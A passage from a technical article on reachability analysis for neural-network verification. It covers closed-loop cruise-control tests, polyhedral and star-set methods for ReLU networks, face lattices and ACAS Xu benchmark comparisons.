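In a control loop, dividing the controller's inputs into cells can multiply the number of state sets at every step. In Xiang and Johnson's example, a plant with two state variables and a controller with five hidden neurons, the finer grid divides the controller's two inputs into 400 cells. If each cell led to a separate state set, and each of those to 400 more, there would soon be too many to handle. They therefore replaced all the sets with their convex hull at every step, which keeps one set per step but includes states that the plant cannot reach. Over ten steps, the estimate stayed outside an unsafe square and contained all 1,000 random trajectories. *Reachable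 Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models*, the group's chapter on neural network models of dynamic systems, treats a related loop in which the network models the plant and the calculation feeds the network's predictions back in as inputs.

### The cruise control test

The main closed-loop test in the 2020 paper is an adaptive cruise control system. The network has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons. It sets the car's acceleration every 0.2 seconds, based on the driver's chosen speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, and the distance and relative speed of the car in front. Both cars start at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, 83 to 86 metres apart, and the car in front brakes hard. The distance between them must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed.

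Xiang and colleagues used 100,000 simulations to guide the bisection, and they used CORA, an existing reachability program, to compute the motion of the cars. The estimated distances stayed above the limit for the full five seconds, or 25 sampling periods, and 100 random trajectories all lay inside the estimate. This is a proof about a network and a nonlinear plant together, but the property is easy to satisfy. At 30.2 metres per second, the required distance is 52.3 metres. According to the paper's equations, the braking car shortens the gap by no more than about 26 metres in five seconds, even if the car behind holds its speed. At least 57 metres would remain, so a controller that never braked would also have passed. The proof mainly rules out the network making the car speed up. Over six seconds, the network would have had to react to keep the required distance.

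### How the error accumulates

The algorithm passes a set of states and a set of controls to the plant without recording which state produced which control. The tool in step 4 therefore has to allow for every combination, including pairs that never occur. For example, if the plant's next state is $x + u$ and the controller computes $u = -x/2$, the state halves at every step. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, then $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and so does the next state. But treating the two sets separately allows $x = 1$ together with $u = 0.5$, so the calculated range is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the true state is within 0.001 of zero, but the calculated range extends to about 58 in both directions, which makes a stable system appear unstable.

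Dividing the states into small cells helps if the algorithm pairs each cell with its own controls. With cells of radius 0.1, the first step of the example gives −0.6 to 0.6. A more thorough remedy is to keep the control as a formula in the state, so that $x - x/2$ simplifies to exactly $x/2$. Better bounds on the network don't help in this example, because the control set is already exact.

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) finds that early attempts to combine network analysis with plant analysis often suffered from significant over-approximation. Much of the later work is meant to preserve the link between state and control. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to treat the controller and the plant as a single function and bound that function directly, one time step at a time. This preserves the link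 within each step, but the links between the state variables are still lost between steps if only a box is passed on.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, go further by joining all the time steps into one large graph. Their program, CLIPPER, encloses the plant's nonlinear motion between linear bounds, so it can pass linear functions through both plant and network and keep the correlations across steps. Where the bounds are too loose, it extends guided bisection by either dividing a range of states or fixing whether a neuron is active, and it checks many of the resulting cases in parallel on graphics processors. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools.

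They still name scale as the central obstacle, because the best solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion found in real autonomous systems. Tools that analyse the network and plant separately, as the Vanderbilt algorithm does, handle large networks better but have to translate between two kinds of set. Others, including recent versions of CORA, represent the two in the same way and can analyse them together, but can analyse the network only with the mathematics of control theory. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to ease the problem by combining the forward calculation with a backward one, which starts from a target region and finds the earlier states that lead there. The combination improved the performance of reachability analysis.

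## How were exact sets computed for ReLU networks, and why did star sets take over?

A ReLU network is linear on any region of inputs where no neuron changes sign, so its exact output set consists of finitely many flat pieces. The December 2017 method finds every piece and stores it as a polyhedron. This removes the "uncertain" verdict, but the computation is slow even for small networks. Much of the group's later work on exact sets was about storing the pieces more efficiently.

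### Cutting a polyhedron by signs

Suppose the inputs to a layer fill a polyhedron, $Ax \le b$. The method considers every pattern of active and inactive neurons. For each pattern, let $P$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The inputs that produce this pattern satisfy

$$Ax \le b, \qquad P(Wx + \theta) \ge 0, \qquad (I - P)(Wx + \theta) \le 0$$

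These are all linear inequalities, so the inputs form a smaller polyhedron, $\mathcal{X}_P$. On this polyhedron the layer is a linear map, which keeps the active coordinates and sets the others to zero:

$$\mathcal{Y}_P = \{P(Wx + \theta) : x \in \mathcal{X}_P\}$$

The union of these pieces over all patterns is the layer's exact output set, and each piece becomes an input polyhedron for the next layer.

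For example, suppose that the weighted sums of a two-neuron layer fill the line segment from (−1, 2) to (2, −1). The signs divide it into three parts:

- Between (−1, 2) and (0, 1), the first coordinate is negative. Setting it to zero gives the segment from (0, 2) to (0, 1).
- Between (0, 1) and (1, 0), neither coordinate is negative, and the segment stays as it is.
- Between (1, 0) and (2, −1), the second coordinate is negative. Setting it to zero gives the segment from (1, 0) to (2, 0).

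The output is a bent path of three segments. It isn't convex, because the point (1, 1) lies halfway between (0, 2) and (2, 0) but not on the path, so no single polyhedron can describe it exactly.

The preprint's theorems give the mixed-sign pieces as $Wx + \theta$, omitting the $P$ that the derivation requires. As printed, the formula would return the original segment, including its negative coordinates. The software presumably applies $P$, since all 8,000 simulated outputs in the paper's test fell inside the computed set.

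### What exactness costs

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a random network with three inputs, seven hidden layers of seven neurons, and two outputs. The output set consisted of 1,250 polyhedra. The 49 hidden neurons could in theory have produced $2^{49}$, or about 563 trillion, but most sign patterns never occur. Seven planes can cut three-dimensional space into at most 64 regions, so the first layer can produce at most 64 of its 128 patterns, and in this test it produced 20.

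The computation took 1,238 seconds, or 705 on four cores. Xiang and colleagues then checked the result against two unsafe squares and got a definite answer for each. The network was safe for the square centred on (0, 0) and unsafe for the one centred on (0, 5). Once the exact set is known, each further such check needs only a little linear programming.

The algorithm tries every sign pattern on every polyhedron, including those that turn out to be empty. A layer with seven neurons requires 128 attempts per polyhedron. An ACAS Xu layer, with 50 neurons, would require $2^{50}$ attempts, about a quadrillion, for the first polyhedron alone.

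In *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2019), Tran, Musau and colleagues avoided this by handling the neurons one at a time. Their program cuts a polyhedron only where a neuron's input can change sign within it, so it never tries the activation patterns that would follow from an empty piece. It could analyse some ACAS Xu networks, but slowly. In one case, computing an output set of only 188 polyhedra took 2,138 seconds on four cores, or about 11 seconds per polyhedron.

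### Polyhedra in a control loop

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, applied the polyhedral method to systems that follow one of several linear laws at each time step and are controlled by a ReLU network. The program replaces the growing collection of sets with its convex hull at every step, as Xiang and Johnson's closed-loop algorithm does, so the result is an over-approximation.

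In the example, the system alternates between two laws, and its controller has four hidden neurons. The estimate proved the system safe for five steps. Over ten steps, the estimate overlapped the unsafe region, so the verdict was uncertain, although none of 400 simulated trajectories entered that region.

Xiang and colleagues say the algorithm would be exact without the convex hulls. An exact result would require matching each control with the state that produced it, but the network calculation passes on only the set of controls.

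### What a star set stores

A star set describes a piece by a centre $c$, some basis vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and linear inequalities on the coefficients that combine them:

$$\Theta = \Bigl\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i v_i \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\Bigr\}$$

Any bounded polyhedron can be written as a star set. Researchers had used star sets to verify large linear systems before Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied them to ReLU networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

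To pass a star through a layer's weights, the program replaces $c$ with $Wc + \theta$ and each $v_i$ with $Wv_i$. The inequalities on $\alpha$ don't change. To split a star at neuron $j$, it makes two copies and adds an inequality to each, requiring coordinate $j$ to be non-negative in one and non-positive in the other. In the non-positive copy, it then sets entry $j$ of the centre and of every basis vector to zero.

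The segment from (−1, 2) to (2, −1) is a star with centre (0, 1), one basis vector (1, −1), and $-1 \le \alpha \le 2$. The first coordinate is $\alpha$ and the second is $1 - \alpha$, so the splits fall at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$:

| Range of $\alpha$ | Centre | Basis vector | Output segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 0 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 2) to (0, 1) |
| 0 to 1 | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) to (1, 0) |
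| 1 to 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) to (2, 0) |

The same steps are harder for a polyhedron stored as inequalities on $x$. If $W$ has an inverse, the program can substitute $x = W^{-1}(y - \theta)$ to get inequalities on $y$. But a map that sets a coordinate to zero has no inverse, so the program has to find the polyhedron's corners, map them, and compute the new inequalities from the mapped corners. Converting between inequalities and corners takes a lot of computation in both directions, partly because a polyhedron with relatively few inequalities can have a huge number of corners. For example, a box of images with 784 pixels has 1,568 inequalities and $2^{784}$ corners.

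Stars also have drawbacks. To find out whether a neuron can change sign, the algorithm may have to solve two linear programs, one for the neuron's lowest value and one for its highest, and these grow with every added inequality. Stars also don't reduce the number of pieces, which in the worst case is still $2^N$ for $N$ neurons. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Tran and colleagues used exact stars to prove that a network with 140 neurons kept its classification when every pixel changed by up to 0.0058, but the software ran out of memory for larger changes.

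The program can also use the coefficients to trace unsafe outputs back to their inputs. In the table, $\alpha$ still gives the position on the original segment, even after the layer has flattened two of its parts. If part of an output star is unsafe, the program can apply the inequalities on $\alpha$ that define that part to the original input star and obtain every input responsible. In one ACAS Xu test, 60 of 421 output stars reached an unsafe region. The program found the complete set of unsafe inputs in under a second, whereas random tests can find only individual ones.

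### Approximate stars

The 2019 star paper also describes a faster method that never splits. When a neuron's input $x$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the program introduces a new coefficient $y$ for the neuron's output and encloses the ReLU function in a triangle:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u(x - l)}{u - l}$$

The method keeps a single star and adds one coefficient and three inequalities to it for each such neuron. For the example segment, it gives the four-sided region with corners (0, 1), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 0). The true output makes up three of its sides. The region also contains points that the layer can't produce, such as (1, 1), but its area is 1.5, compared with 4 for the box from interval arithmetic.

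Because the star is an over-approximation, the method is sound but incomplete.

### Results on ACAS Xu

In the star paper, Tran and colleagues compared exact stars with polyhedra on 17 combinations of network and safety property, using 90 cores for both. For polyhedra, they used their own neuron-by-neuron program from earlier in 2019 rather than the original 2017 algorithm, which would have been far slower. They report that stars were on average more than 70 times faster. This figure is a lower bound, because the polyhedral program reached its one-hour time limit in seven cases, and the average counts most of those as taking exactly one hour. In the ten cases it completed, stars were about 50 times faster on average.

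The paper also reports that exact stars were 19 times faster than Reluplex, but this was due more to the hardware than to the method, because Reluplex doesn't run in parallel. In a test on a single core, stars took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653.

Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, presented the group's methods as a software tool with an improved star algorithm. Three of its results can be set beside those from the first polyhedral paper, because both used four cores of the same model of processor. The property requires the network not to report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching:

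| ACAS Xu network | Pieces in the output set | Polyhedra (2019) | Exact stars (2020) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N2,4 | 345 | 4,638 s | 2.4 s |
| N2,9 | 188 | 2,138 s | 2.1 s |
| N5,9 | 107 | 1,037 s | 2.0 s |

Both programs found the same number of pieces, so the difference comes entirely from the work done on each piece. Some of the difference comes from the improved algorithm, which estimates many neuron ranges without solving a linear program.

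Tran and colleagues ran NNV on all 45 networks for this property, number 3 in the standard set, and for property 4, in which the aircraft ahead is moving away more slowly. They left polyhedra out of the comparison because the program timed out on most networks. The other methods gave these results:

| Method | Property 3: safe / unsafe / unknown | Time | Property 4: safe / unsafe / unknown | Time |
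| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact stars | 42 / 3 / 0 | 1,371 s | 42 / 3 / 0 | 470 s |
| Approximate stars | 29 / 0 / 16 | 52 s | 32 / 0 / 13 | 19 s |
| Reluplex | 42 / 3 / 0 | 28,454 s | 42 / 3 / 0 | 11,880 s |
| ReluVal | 42 / 3 / 0 | 416 s | 42 / 3 / 0 | 27 s |

(The paper's text says that "SAT" means safe and "UNSAT" unsafe, but its results use the labels the other way round.)

The approximate star method verified about 70% of the safe networks in a small fraction of the time. Zonotopes, a kind of set that is formed by stretching and skewing a box and takes less computation, proved only two networks safe for property 3 and one for property 4.

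ReluVal was the fastest complete method in this test. It bounds the outputs with a refined form of interval arithmetic and divides the inputs where the bounds are too loose, much like guided bisection. It never computes the exact output set, so the exact set was more than a user needed for a single yes-or-no question. The exact set is worth computing to check several properties over the same inputs or to find every unsafe input.

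### Face lattices

Stars avoid calculating a polyhedron's corners. The method in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps the corners throughout, along with a face lattice, which is a record of which corners belong to which edges, which edges belong to which faces, and so on. To see whether a neuron changes sign, the program checks for corners on both sides of the dividing plane, which needs no linear program. If it finds them, it adds a corner wherever an edge crosses the plane and derives the new faces from the existing lattice. The layer's weights move the corners but leave the lattice unchanged.

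Yang and colleagues tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks with a five-hour limit for each run. Properties 1 and 2 cover a much larger range of inputs than the other two, and the exact star method timed out on 31 of the 45 networks for each of them. The face lattice method settled every case. It took about 8.7 hours in total for property 1 and 255 seconds for property 2, where it reused the output sets from property 1. ReluVal took under eight minutes for property 1 and nearly eight hours for property 2, so its total time for the two properties was similar to that of the face lattice method.

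On property 3, the face lattice method took 511 seconds and the exact star method took 7,457, about fifteen times as long. The NNV paper reports 1,371 seconds for the same star computation on the same model of processor with fewer cores, so Yang and colleagues were probably using an older version of the star program. The NNV time is less than three times the face lattice time.

Face lattices suit networks with few inputs. Yang and colleagues used one to compute 462,833 output pieces for a network with three inputs and 3,057 neurons, while exact stars timed out after ten hours on the same task. But they acknowledge that face lattices become complicated in high dimensions. For a box of 784-pixel images, a face lattice would have to list all $2^{784}$ corners. Stars can at least represent such a box. NNV also includes a version called ImageStar, in which images replace the centre and basis vectors.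 Tran and colleagues report using it to analyse image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters.

### Stars in control loops

Stars also help preserve the link between state and control. If a plant's state is $x = \alpha$ and the controller computes $u = -\alpha/2$, both use the same coefficient, so the next state $x + u$ is exactly $\alpha/2$. With separate sets for $x$ and $u$, the same system had appeared unstable. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues developed exact and approximate star algorithms for such loops. In NNV, the exact version works only for linear plants, and its number of stars grows quickly with each step. The approximate version replaces all the stars with one box after every step, which again discards the links between state variables.

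NNV's main closed-loop test is another adaptive cruise control system. The controller is a ReLU network, and the car in front brakes harder than in the group's other test. If the following car held its speed, the gap of roughly 60 metres would shrink by at least 51 metres in five seconds, and by more if the car in front started slower, so this time the network has to brake. With a linear model of the cars, NNV proved the system safe if the car in front started at 27 metres per second or more, and found violations below that. When a small friction term was added, which makes the model nonlinear, NNV found violations at every starting speed. Tran and colleagues had trained the network on the linear model, and they take the result as a warning about controllers trained in simulation.

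### Star sets and newer tools

Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, compared NNV's approximate stars with α-CROWN, which tightens CROWN's linear bounds by optimisation, and with CORA, which uses zonotopes. They generated 2,700 random tanh networks with 10 to 40 inputs and up to six hidden layers, and measured each tool's output ranges against those from their own method:

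| Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | NNV | α-CROWN | CORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 16 | +36% | −2% | +16% |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | +57% | −25% | +11% |
| 40 | 2 | 64 | +65% | +19% | +23% |
| 40 | 6 | 64 | +88% | +25% | +29% |

A positive figure means a wider, less precise range. NNV gave the widest ranges of the three tools in each case. α-CROWN was slower than NNV on the smallest networks and took about the same time on the largest, although it ran on a graphics processor and NNV did not. CORA was much faster than NNV, taking at most 0.13 seconds per network.

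These results don't carry over directly to ReLU networks, where stars can also be exact. Tanh is smooth, so splitting by sign doesn't make the network linear, and NNV can only approximate the network's output set. For such networks, approximate stars no longer match the precision of other methods.
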